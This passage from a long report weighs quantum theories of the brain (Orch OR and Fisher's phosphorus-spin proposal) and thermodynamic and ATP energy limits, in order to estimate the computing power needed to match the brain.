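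### The missing qubit

The chemists and physicists Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and colleagues objected that tubulin cannot do what the original theory required. In 2009, they showed that its proposed switch between two shapes is an irreversible chemical reaction, whereas a qubit must be able to move between states without losing coherence. Hameroff and Penrose had also relied on Fröhlich condensation to protect superpositions. In this hypothetical effect, energy supplied to many molecules gathers in one shared vibration. The group's calculations showed that the vibration would be extremely incoherent. Even the classical effects of condensation would require parts of the system to be hotter than 500 kelvin, or about 227 °C.

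Hameroff and Penrose accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that changing tubulin's shape so often would use too much energy and produce too much heat, but said the theory needs only small shifts in electron clouds. They also proposed magnetic states of electrons, and possibly of atomic nuclei, as alternatives.

Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013), in *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness*, replied that none of these alternatives specifies a usable qubit. For example, the attraction between electron clouds comes from constant fluctuations, and a fluctuation isn't a stable state that can represent 0 or 1. They added that quantum processes involving moving electrons usually lose coherence within 10^-14 to 3 × 10^-11 seconds, and even the longest of these times is almost a billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds. The lack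 of a specified qubit is a harder objection to answer than Tegmark's, because nobody can calculate how long a qubit would last, or how much computation it would do, without knowing what it is.

### Experiments on light, electricity and gravity

Experiments have found evidence of quantum effects in microtubules, and some suggest that drugs acting on microtubules alter anaesthesia. None has shown that a quantum state in a microtubule affects when a neuron fires.

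The best evidence for a quantum effect in microtubules involves tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In superradiance, many molecules share an excitation in a single quantum state and emit light faster than one molecule would alone. In *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2023) simulated superradiance in networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans, including bundles of microtubules like those in axons. They then measured the fraction of absorbed light that real samples emitted.

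| Sample | Fraction emitted after absorbing 280-nanometre light | Fraction emitted after absorbing 295-nanometre light |
|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Separate tubulins | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Microtubules | 17.6% | 14.7% |

The increase from separate tubulins to microtubules is consistent with superradiance. But the measurement is indirect, and the researchers could not test larger bundles, partly because these scatter too much light. The samples were proteins in a salt solution, so the experiment did not test whether the effect has any role in neurons. Living cells emit very faint light, but Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that its connection with tryptophan networks is far from clear. Superradiance also shortens excitations, so it doesn't help explain how a superposition could last for milliseconds.

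Anaesthetics slightly reduce how far such excitations travel. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) describes measurements in which the distance fell from 6.6 nanometres to between 5.6 and 5.8. A tubulin is about 8 nanometres long, so a typical excitation travels less than the length of one tubulin even without anaesthetic. The measurements show that anaesthetics affect microtubules, but not that this effect causes unconsciousness.

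Hameroff and Penrose rely more on experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan. The group reported that single microtubules, normally good insulators, conduct electricity well at particular frequencies, including 8.9 million cycles per second. Hameroff and Penrose regard this as clear evidence of quantum coherence at brain temperature. They also infer from a resonance at 10,000 cycles per second that a superposition lasts for a ten-thousandth of a second. But classical objects also resonate, and the frequency of a resonance doesn't show how long a superposition lasts.

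Physicists have also tested the idea that gravity causes collapse. The simplest mathematical version of this idea predicts that charged particles constantly emit faint radiation. Physicists can look for this radiation deep underground, where rock shields their detectors from cosmic rays. Derakhshani and colleagues (2022) used the results of such a search to argue that Orch OR is highly implausible if it relies on this version. Versions that predict no radiation remain possible. These experiments don't involve microtubules, so even detecting the radiation would not have shown that neurons use gravitational collapse.

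*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026) finds no empirical evidence that microtubules sustain long-lived quantum coherence at body temperature, and no demonstration that they do quantum processing in a living animal. Even *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025), which tries to strengthen Orch OR, says nobody has yet proved that microtubules in different neurons share quantum states, which the theory requires.

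### Microtubule drugs and anaesthesia

If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might weaken the anaesthetics' effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this in eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They gave the rats isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, and measured how long each took to stop righting itself when turned on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, a microtubule-stabilising cancer drug that reaches the brain, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (p = 0.0016). The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

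But the rats were always tested without the drug first, so they might have become more tolerant of isoflurane by the later sessions. In four other rats that never received epothilone B, the time also rose by 69 seconds over repeated sessions, although over a longer period. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain about 40 seconds of the increase in the main group. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the main result was 13 to 43 seconds, which includes that 40-second estimate. A group of untreated rats on the same schedule would have made the result much more convincing.

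Later work makes an interaction between microtubule drugs and anaesthetics more plausible. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, describes a mouse study that also found an interaction. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026), a critical review, reports that experiments with other microtubule drugs broadly replicated the result. Evidence from people is weaker. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which breast cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs needed more opioids during surgery, but not significantly more anaesthetic. Those drugs generally reach the brain poorly.

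Even a reliable effect on anaesthesia wouldn't show that microtubules use quantum states. A drug that changes microtubules could alter the transport of receptors or other supplies, and so change how neurons respond to an anaesthetic. Khan and colleagues also cite an experiment that they interpret as showing that microtubule activity regulates axonal firing. If they are right, a neuron model might need to include microtubules, but not necessarily every tubulin. Suppose 100 slowly changing quantities can describe the microtubules' influence on each neuron, and a computer updates each quantity once a second using 10 FLOP. That would take 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, well within the standard range.

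## Proposed nuclear-spin entanglement and the cost of matching a quantum brain

Matthew Fisher, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has proposed that the brain stores quantum information in atomic nuclei. Superpositions in microtubules would involve electrons and proteins, which the surrounding water and ions disturb strongly, but nuclei interact with their surroundings much more weakly.

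### Fisher's proposal

Many atomic nuclei have a property called spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets. The spin of a phosphorus nucleus can serve as a qubit, because a measurement always finds it pointing either up or down. In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) chose phosphorus by elimination. Among the common elements in living things, only hydrogen and phosphorus have nuclei with a spin that electric fields don't disturb.

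The proposal depends on entanglement. Two qubits are entangled if nobody can fully describe their joint state by describing each one separately. In Fisher's example, measuring one spin as up guarantees that the other is down, however far apart they are. The proposed process has five steps:

1. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, a by-product of the cell's use of ATP, into two phosphate ions. Fisher argues that this happens easily only when the two phosphorus spins are entangled, so the separated phosphates start out entangled.
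2. The phosphates join with calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, each with nine calcium ions and six phosphates. Almost all calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin, so they shield the phosphorus. If two entangled phosphates end up in different clusters, the clusters are entangled too.
3. Neurons take in fluid from outside when they recycle the vesicles that release neurotransmitter. The clusters break up inside the acidic vesicles, and their phosphates pass into the cell and form new clusters.
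4. Two clusters that meet inside a neuron can bind only if their spin states match in a particular way. Binding therefore acts as a measurement, and it changes the chance that their entangled partners will bind in another neuron.
5. The bound clusters break down and release 18 calcium ions. Calcium makes the neuron release more glutamate, so the next neuron is more likely to fire.

Fisher calls this "an intricate story", and each step needs separate evidence. If the clusters behave as he assumes, entanglement could affect them strongly. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (Halpern and Crosson, 2019) gives an example in which entanglement raises the probability of binding from 33.6% to 100%.

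### How long the entanglement could last

Fisher calculated that hydrogen nuclei in nearby water would turn the phosphorus spins about 10^3 times a second. But a cluster tumbles about 10^11 times a second, so these disturbances almost cancel out:

t ≈ 10^11 / (10^3)² = 10^5 seconds, or about a day

He and his colleagues later raised the estimate to 21 days. Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, found that this calculation leaves out a stronger disturbance, the effect of the phosphorus nuclei in each cluster on one another. Including it gave a strict upper limit of 37 minutes. They suspected a few seconds was more likely, because dissolved oxygen, contact with proteins and the exchange of phosphates with the surroundings would also disturb the spins.

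The entanglement also spreads among the spins inside each cluster. In Player and Hore's simulation of two clusters, the probability of finding the original pair in its entangled state fell within a second from 100% to 25%, the same as for two unrelated spins, even without outside disturbance. The pair is entangled only when this probability exceeds 50%, and it rose above that level again only occasionally.

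*The Biological Qubit* (Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues, 2022) simulated 102 possible shapes of the Posner molecule. In 95% of them, the pair lost its entanglement in less than a second. The molecule also kept changing shape and mostly lacked the symmetry that Fisher's binding rule requires.

Entanglement lasted much longer, 100 to 1,000 seconds, in the calcium phosphate dimer, a smaller cluster with four phosphates and fewer spins to interfere with one another. But nobody appears to have observed this dimer in an experiment.

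| Estimate | How long the entanglement lasts |
|---|---|
| Fisher, original | about 1 day |
| Fisher and colleagues, revised | 21 days |
| Player and Hore, upper limit | 37 minutes |
| Player and Hore, more likely value | a few seconds |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Posner molecules | under 1 second in 95% of shapes |
| Agarwal and colleagues, dimers | 100 to 1,000 seconds |

These times limit how far apart the neurons could be. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a Posner molecule would take about 14 hours to drift one centimetre through water. The time needed grows with the square of the distance, so the molecule would move about 0.045 mm in a second, and a dimer drifting at the same rate would move about 1.4 mm in 1,000 seconds. A Posner molecule might therefore reach a neighbouring cell before losing its entanglement, but it would have to get inside and meet another Posner molecule in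 that time too.

Adams and Petruccione (2025), in *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition*, are sympathetic to the idea but say that experiments have not yet confirmed long-lived spin states or useful entanglement in the brain. They also find no convincing account of how the spins would affect a cell's chemistry. They suggest that nuclei could pass their information to electrons, whose spins are known to affect some chemical reactions, but that would add another unconfirmed step.

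### Experiments with isotopes

Isotopes of an element have almost the same chemistry but can differ in nuclear spin. If swapping one for another changes a biological process, spin may be involved. Lithium is the best-studied case because it treats bipolar disorder, and Fisher suggested that it might do so by entering Posner molecules and disturbing their spins.

Straub, Patel and colleagues, including Fisher, tested whether lithium isotopes affect how calcium phosphate forms in water in *Evidence for a possible quantum effect* (2025). They added calcium to solutions of phosphate and either lithium-6 or lithium-7, then measured how much light the growing particles scattered over five minutes. At pH 8.1, the lithium-7 solution scattered more light, although the average particle size was the same, which suggests that it contained more large particles. At pH 7.4, there was no difference.

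This result fits Fisher's theory. Lithium-7 should disturb the phosphorus spins faster, so two clusters whose spins prevented them from binding would soon get another chance to bind. But Straub and colleagues describe this mechanism as speculative. The effect appeared only in a narrow range of pH, and the lithium concentration was hundreds of times higher than in a patient's blood. Lithium-7 is also about 17% heavier than lithium-6, which could explain the effect without spin. Straub and colleagues discount this explanation partly because, they say, the two isotopes diffuse through water at the same rate, but *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* (Delacour, Deline and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements that found different rates.

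The evidence from animals is mixed. Delacour and colleagues review experiments in which the isotopes had different effects on how rats cared for their young, and in which lithium-6 reduced drug-induced hyperactivity more than lithium-7 did. The isotopes also differed in their effect on how much calcium could be stored in mitochondria, which produce the cell's energy. But they had the same effect on sodium channels, a protein that exchanges lithium for calcium, and two enzymes that lithium is thought to act on. Nobody had tested whether the difference in calcium storage changes signalling in living neurons, and Delacour and colleagues describe the importance of the isotope effects as "to be determined".

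Another hint comes from a 2018 experiment, cited by Straub and colleagues, in which isotopes of the anaesthetic gas xenon were less potent in mice if they had nuclear spin. The result doesn't favour Fisher's theory in particular, since other researchers have explained it with pairs of electrons. *Testing the Brain Wave Hypothesis* (2024) uses it to support an unrelated theory about a wave that represents space in the brain.

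Calcium would allow a more direct test, because every Posner molecule contains it. Fisher suggested that calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, unlike ordinary calcium-40, might harm mice and rats that eat it for a long time. *Quantum theories of consciousness* lists a related prediction of his theory, that the two isotopes may affect consciousness differently.

Nuclear spin can change the speed of a local chemical reaction, so even a confirmed isotope effect would not show that distant neurons share entanglement. A neuron model can represent such a local effect with a different reaction rate.

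### An MRI signal that follows the heartbeat

Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez used MRI to look for entanglement in the brain. Their 2018 paper, *Cardiac-evoked long-range quantum entanglement in the conscious brain*, reports an unexpected signal that rose with each heartbeat in 40 volunteers, but only when they were awake. They interpreted the signal as entanglement between nuclear spins, and published a further account in 2022. They argued that if brain activity creates entanglement, that activity cannot be purely classical.

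The Neuroscience News headline *Our Brains Use Quantum Computation* goes well beyond the researchers' statement that they "may have witnessed entanglement". Their inference is also open to doubt, because ordinary fluids can produce the same kind of MRI signal, though a much weaker one. The argument therefore depends on ruling out every ordinary reason for a stronger signal, including the movement of blood and tissue with each heartbeat and the changes in circulation and breathing when someone falls asleep. The scans also didn't record neurons firing, so they can't show that the signal is related to computation.

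### Four ways quantum physics could matter

The computing power needed to match the brain depends on what any quantum processes in it do, not just on whether they exist.

| What the brain relies on | What a computer would have to do | Effect on the brain compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry inside molecules | Use measured reaction rates | None |
| Quantum noise | Generate random numbers | Small |
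| Large-scale quantum computation | Track up to 2^n numbers for n qubits, or find another method | Possibly enormous |
| Non-computable physics | Something no computer can do | No FLOP/s figure is enough |

The brain relies on quantum chemistry, as does everything made of molecules. In some enzymes, particles tunnel through an energy barrier that they could not cross under classical physics, which speeds up the reaction. But a model of the cell needs only the reaction's speed, which chemists can measure. The equations for ion channels also use measured rates, so they already account for any quantum effects on those rates.

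Quantum events might also add noise to neurons, for instance by affecting whether a synapse releases neurotransmitter. A computer can imitate this with pseudo-random numbers, which come from a formula but pass statistical tests for randomness. At 10 FLOP per random number and one number per synaptic event, this would take 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, within the standard range. Carlsmith's high estimate of 100 FLOP per event already allows for random release.

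Entanglement could correlate the noise in two neurons, but imitating this in small cases also takes little computation. In Fisher's simplest example, two entangled pairs of clusters are split between two neurons. A computer can calculate the probability of each of the four outcomes (the clusters bind in both neurons, only in the first, only in the second, or in neither) and choose one with a single random number. Each entangled pair has nine possible combinations of spin states in Fisher's model, so the calculation has only 81 terms. If the calculation took 1,000 FLOP and were done once a second for every neuron, the total would be 10^14 FLOP/s.

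### The cost of simulating entangled qubits

The computation can grow much faster when many qubits are entangled with one another. A single qubit has two amplitudes, *a* for up and *b* for down. A second, separate qubit has amplitudes *c* and *d*. The pair has four possible results, and their amplitudes are products of these numbers:

| Result | Two separate qubits | Fisher's entangled pair |
|---|---|---|
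| Up, up | ac | 0 |
| Up, down | ad | 1/√2 |
| Down, up | bc | −1/√2 |
| Down, down | bd | 0 |

No choice of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* produces the last column. For *ac* to be 0, either *a* or *c* must be 0, but then *ad* or *bc* is 0 as well. A computer therefore has to store all four amplitudes of the entangled pair. Three qubits have eight possible results, and each further qubit doubles the number, so the general state of n entangled qubits takes 2^n amplitudes. If the qubits were all separate, 2n would be enough.

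| Entangled qubits | Amplitudes | Memory at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 bytes |
| 6 (one Posner molecule) | 64 | 1 kilobyte |
| 12 (two Posner molecules) | 4,096 | 66 kilobytes |
| 30 | 10^9 | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | 10^15 | 18,000 terabytes |
| 300 | 2 × 10^90 | more bytes than there are atoms in the observable universe |

An operation on one qubit can change every amplitude, and updating each one takes about 14 FLOP. At 1,000 operations a second, directly simulating 43 fully entangled qubits would take more than 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's standard estimate for the whole brain, and simulating 56 would take 10^21. Eight Posner molecules contain 48 phosphorus nuclei. If the brain could entangle all 48 and control them precisely, directly simulating them would take more computing power than Carlsmith's estimate, even though the eight molecules together are far smaller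 than a synapse.

But the amount of computation needed to simulate qubits doesn't depend only on how many there are. A million separate entangled pairs take only 4 million amplitudes, because a computer can store each pair on its own. Physicists also have shortcuts for many states with limited entanglement. The exponential growth in computation applies to large groups of qubits that stay entangled through a complicated series of operations. In the simulations of Posner molecules, even a single pair usually lost its entanglement within a second.

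### Whether the brain's tasks need a quantum speed-up

*Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (Wendin, 2019) describes a widespread view that the brain is too complex for an ordinary computer to simulate efficiently, which leads some people to look for quantum effects behind its abilities. But something can be very hard to simulate without doing any useful computation. An exact quantum simulation of a cup of coffee is far beyond any computer, yet a simple formula predicts how fast the coffee cools. Similarly, a brain could contain quantum states that are extremely hard to simulate, while a different method produces the same behaviour with little computation.

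For quantum computation to raise the brain compute estimate, it would have to affect the signals that neurons send and help with tasks that take far more computation by ordinary methods. The best-known quantum algorithm with an enormous advantage factors large numbers, which people are very bad at. Grover's algorithm gives a smaller speedup for searches. It finds one item among a million in about 1,000 quantum steps, compared with up to a million checks on an ordinary computer. If a person searched a million memories this way ten times a second, and each check took 1,000 FLOP, an ordinary computer could do the same with 10^10 FLOP/s.

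Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, conclude that quantum computation is irrelevant to explaining how brains produce thought. The group included Paul Thagard, who argued that molecules matter to the mind. The researchers say that quantum effects have the wrong timing for neural processing, that there are substantial physical obstacles, and that nothing in psychology requires a quantum explanation. Fisher's 2015 proposal is partly an answer to the timing argument, since nuclear spins can last much longer than other quantum states. It doesn't identify a mental ability that needs a quantum speed-up, so the argument from psychology still stands. Any task that AI systems already perform on ordinary chips doesn't need a quantum speed-up.

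If someone found such an ability, FLOP/s would be a misleading measure of how hard it is to match, because engineers could build a quantum computer instead of simulating one. Adams and Petruccione point out that a 1998 design by the physicist Bruce Kane uses phosphorus nuclei as qubits, protected by silicon atoms that have no nuclear spin.

If the brain relies on non-computable physics, as Penrose proposed, the problem is of a different kind. His proposal contradicts Carlsmith's starting assumption that sufficiently powerful computers can in principle perform any cognitive task the brain can. A forecaster who gives Penrose's view a 1% chance should assign that 1% to the possibility that ordinary computers never match the brain at some tasks, and base the rest of the forecast on the usual estimates.

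## Energy limits on computation inside neurons

Estimates of the computation inside neurons differ by many orders of magnitude, and biologists often lack the measurements to choose between them. Checking the estimates against the brain's energy use requires little knowledge of how neurons work. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and some kinds of computation need a minimum amount of energy per step.

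### The Landauer limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information gives off heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without checking. The cell could be in two states before the reset and only one afterwards. A system's entropy is the logarithm of the number of states it could be in, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant *k*, so the cell's entropy falls by k × ln 2. Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature *T* takes an amount of energy equal to *T* times the entropy added. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum heat for each erased bit is:

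k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at a given temperature, gives about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, explains that the relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, because the brain's heat has to leave through them. Cold air outside the head therefore doesn't raise the maximum rate.

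The brain also spends energy on tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins. These tasks use about a fifth of the total according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, and about 40% according to the estimates Carlsmith cites. Subtracting either share lowers the ceiling by less than a factor of two.

### From bit erasures to FLOP/s

A computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit answer erases at least eight bits. If the brain did ordinary digital arithmetic, its energy supply would therefore allow at most about 9 × 10^20 such additions per second. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. An efficient conventional circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases about 512 bits, so the limit for multiplications would be about 10^19 per second.

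But a computation doesn't have to erase information. An operation is reversible if its inputs can be worked out from its outputs. For example, an adder that outputs both the sum and one of the original numbers is reversible, because subtraction recovers the other number. Riedel points to a 1989 algorithm by Charles Bennett that makes large computations reversible and slows them by a factor of two or three at worst. In principle, factoring the product of two primes doesn't have to erase any bits, because the product and its factors determine each other, but it can take an enormous number of FLOP.

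A single physical step in the brain might also take many FLOP to imitate. Carlsmith illustrates this by adding mortar to his bridge example. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds, a builder can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough to replace it, but only if the old bridge is made of brick. A steel bridge might contain hardly any mortar and still take many bricks to replace.

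Carlsmith therefore needs two more premises to get from bit erasures to FLOP/s. The first is that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit on average. The second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation.

Riedel and Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, found these premises plausible. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, Kaplan said that computers generally erase about one bit per operation and seldom do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it. Riedel argued that perception has to discard information. For example, trillions of photons from a flying rock reach the eye, and the brain reduces them to a decision to dodge left or right.

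That example shows that vision as a whole erases many bits, but not that every step does. Paul Christiano doubted that irreversible operations are the natural default. He suggested that brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had access to useful ones.

Kaplan thought the brain's computation was many orders of magnitude below the limit set by Landauer's principle. He compared using the principle here to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He also found it implausible that animals with very few neurons do a lot of computing inside each one. Since neurons are similar across species, he doubted that human neurons do either. This second argument is less persuasive, because an animal with only a few hundred neurons might have the most to gain from computing more inside each one.

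### The energy that neural events use

The better argument against reversible computing in the brain is that neurons waste a lot of energy. The table gives energies in units of kT, the scale of random thermal motion, which is about 4 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The synaptic figures come from Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, and the spike and V100 figures come from Carlsmith.

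| Event | Energy in kT | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 0.69 | 1 |
| Splitting one ATP molecule | 20 to 25 | about 30 |
| Sending one bit through a synapse | 10^5 | 10^5 |
| Storing one bit in a synapse during learning | 5 × 10^6 | 7 × 10^6 |
| One FLOP on a V100 | 7 × 10^8 | 10^9 |
| One spike in the cortex | 6 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^10 |

Some of this energy makes the signals reliable. If a chemical step releases energy *E*, it runs backwards e^(−E/kT) times as often as it runs forwards. A step that releases 0.69 kT runs backwards half as often as forwards, while one that releases 20 kT, roughly what ATP supplies, runs backwards about once for every 500 million forward steps. Kaplan made the more general point that making a signal large enough to stand out from noise creates waste heat. Diffusion, which carries chemicals across synapses and through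 cells, is also irreversible.

This is strong evidence about the signals neuroscientists know of, but weaker evidence about undiscovered processes, because some of the cell's machinery is very efficient. Carlsmith cites Kempes and colleagues (2017), who calculated that cells use only about ten times the Landauer limit in energy to add each amino acid to a protein. Michael Frank, an expert on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratory, thought that some nearly reversible processes might contribute to computation in the brain.

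Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and that 10^20 to 10^21 is probably more than enough. He acknowledged that his most persuasive arguments concern the energy neurons use and barely depend on Landauer's principle.

### The ATP supply

Many of the proteins that act as switches in neurons use ATP, which sets a tighter limit on computation. One molecule of ATP yields roughly 8 × 10^-20 joules, so 20 watts could power a little over 2 × 10^20 ATP-driven steps per second in the whole brain. The energy budget used for the low estimates of the brain's firing rate implies a similar total, about 1.3 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, given that the cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. If he is right, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s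 would be enough to match the brain's useful computation.

The molecular machinery for learning gets only a small part of this energy supply. Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, estimated how much ATP each process uses at a single dendritic spine in the rat brain.

| Process | ATP molecules per minute |
|---|---|
| Fast synaptic transmission | 8,400,000 |
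| Adding phosphate to proteins during learning | 310,000 to 910,000 |
| Rebuilding actin filaments | 8,100 |
| Pumping out calcium | 6,000 |
| Replacing proteins | 3,700 |
| Recycling the glutamate that triggers learning | 1,600 |

In total, learning uses 4% to 11% as much energy as fast transmission. Even if fast transmission used as much ATP as the whole human brain can make, learning at the same ratio would use at most about 2 × 10^19 ATP molecules per second. At one FLOP per molecule, that would be 200 times the top of the standard estimate. Modeling learning probably takes far less computation, because a model can track the fraction of a protein's sites that carry phosphate instead of each phosphate added.

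The estimate for adding phosphate to proteins is the least certain. Karbowski had almost no data on how fast active proteins other than CaM kinase II pick up phosphate, so he assumed that a tenth of the proteins at the synapse pick it up as fast as that enzyme does. If every site on every protein picked up phosphate that fast, this process alone would use nearly twice as much ATP as fast transmission.

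Rasumov and De Schutter (2014), in *ATP consumption in molecular reactions of neuronal signaling*, take the view that most computation happens in molecules before the cell amplifies and transmits the result. But they found that the ATP used by positive feedback loops, in which a signal reinforces itself, is related to the loop's size. Large molecular circuits of this kind still have to fit within the energy budget.

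The ATP ceiling doesn't cover molecular changes that use no ATP directly, such as molecules binding and separating, proteins flexing between shapes, and channels opening when the voltage changes. For example, about 2,000 calcium ions enter a spine after a signal, and roughly 1,900 of them bind to calcium-buffering proteins. There could be far more than 2 × 10^20 such events per second.

Without an energy source, however, these changes run backwards as often as forwards, so they cannot move a computation forward. Differences in voltage or ion concentration can drive them, but the cell then needs ATP to restore those differences. One ATP molecule contains enough energy to erase at most about 29 bits, so even if the brain used ATP with perfect efficiency, it could not exceed the Landauer ceiling of 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

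### Testing the high estimates

The table shows how much power the brain would need if it literally performed the operations in several estimates. One column assumes that each operation erases one bit at the Landauer limit, and the other assumes that each uses one ATP molecule.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Watts at one bit each | Watts at one ATP each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla's molecular computations | 10^17 | 0.0003 | 0.008 |
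| Microtubules, lowest count | 10^20 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Seven-layer network, cortex only | 3 × 10^20 | 0.9 | 24 |
| Seven-layer network, whole brain | 2 × 10^21 | 6 | 160 |
| Thagard's protein count | 10^23 | 300 | 8,000 |
| Microtubules, highest count | 10^27 | 3 million | 80 million |

The whole-brain figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s comes from the network trained to imitate a rat neuron. The brain could perform that many operations on 20 watts only if each one erased very few bits. If each were an 8-bit operation that erased eight bits, the brain would need 48 watts. With conventional circuits, the multiplications alone would take about 1,500 watts.

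So the brain does not carry out the network's arithmetic step by step, but its neurons could get the same result from the physics of their membranes, using far less energy. The energy test therefore cannot show that a smaller simulation would work unless Carlsmith's two premises are also true. The same applies to the estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating every molecule in the brain.

Thagard's count is more suitable for an energy test, because he treated each protein as a processor that the brain actually uses. If each calculation erased one bit, his count would require 15 times the brain's power. Bhalla's much lower estimate is well within the brain's power, and would still be within it if each computation used a thousand ATP molecules.

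For microtubules, the energy needed depends on whether the computation is classical or quantum. If the brain's tubulin proteins switched 10^27 times per second in total and erased one bit each time, the brain would give off three megawatts of heat. But ideal quantum operations are reversible, so they erase nothing until the system records a result or resets. Hameroff and Penrose propose 40 collapses per second. If each of the 20 billion tubulins in every group of 20,000 neurons left one bit to erase at each collapse, the whole brain would erase about 4 × 10^18 bits per second, which takes only 0.01 watts. The Landauer limit therefore doesn't rule out the quantum version, although keeping the superpositions intact is a separate problem.

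The energy limit is tighter for proposals that rely on light. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites an estimate that protein fibres could reach about 10^13 operations per second through superradiance, compared with 10^3 for a neuron's ordinary electrical mechanisms. An ultraviolet photon with a wavelength of 280 nanometres carries 7 × 10^-19 joules, about as much energy as nine ATP molecules provide. If each operation used up one such photon, 20 watts would support only about 3 × 10^8 operations per second in each neuron.

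### Communication and computation

Carlsmith also used an estimate of how the cortex divides its energy, in which 28% goes to maintaining neurons' resting voltage, 13% to reversing the ion flows from spikes, and another 13% to the spikes themselves. This leaves less than half for learning and everything else, so he suggested, very tentatively, that learning might increase the computation by less than a factor of two.

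Computer chips show why this inference is weak. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that on modern hardware, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much. Someone who judged what a chip does only by where its energy goes might therefore overlook the arithmetic entirely.

The cortex also seems to use far more energy for communication than for computation. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimate that computation in the human cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP, compared with 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. With 0.1 watts, the cortex could power 3 × 10^19 bit erasures per second at the Landauer limit, or about 10^18 ATP-driven steps per second. These ceilings are much lower than those for the whole brain, but they apply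 only to what Levy and Calvert count as computation.

Computation's share of a neuron's energy use depends heavily on that definition. An earlier analysis by Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of the energy to communication and 0.002% to computation. In Levy and Calvert's figures, computation's share is about 3%, more than a thousand times as large. Both analyses estimate that neurons use about 10^8 times the ideal amount of energy, although the 2014 one also predicts that one narrowly defined part of the computation runs close to the physical limit.

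AI forecasters have had a similar dispute. According to *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, one side puts the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. The other side replies that a synapse performs an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a binary switch, and that wiring uses most of the energy. Much of the disagreement is over what the ideal device, with which the brain is being compared, is supposed to do.

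At the other extreme, Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s with an energy efficiency of up to 79%. This estimate is a prediction from a theory, although Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reports it as a finding about the brain. Ma and Guo simulated small groups of neurons, often only five or ten, and found that different starting conditions led to different repeating patterns of activity. They propose that the brain stores and processes information in such patterns.

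Their FLOP/s figure is about 60 times the top of the standard estimate but well within the energy limits. If each FLOP erased eight bits, the computation would use 0.15 watts at the Landauer limit, less than 1% of the brain's 20-watt budget. An efficiency of 79% would require either a much smaller budget or hundreds of bit erasures per FLOP.

### Noise and precision

Noise is another problem for Ma and Guo's proposal. In their simulations, slightly different starting conditions usually produced only weakly correlated patterns. They present this as an ability to tell similar inputs apart, but random variation in a real brain could change the pattern just as easily. A brain could reliably use only the patterns that persist despite its noise.

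The cost of precision can be estimated for a calcium signal. In Karbowski's account, about 100 free calcium ions are available to activate enzymes in a spine after each signal. If ions arrive independently, a signal that averages N ions varies by about √N. Counting levels as distinct when they are two standard deviations apart gives:

Number of levels ≈ √N

Number of bits ≈ ½ × log2(N)

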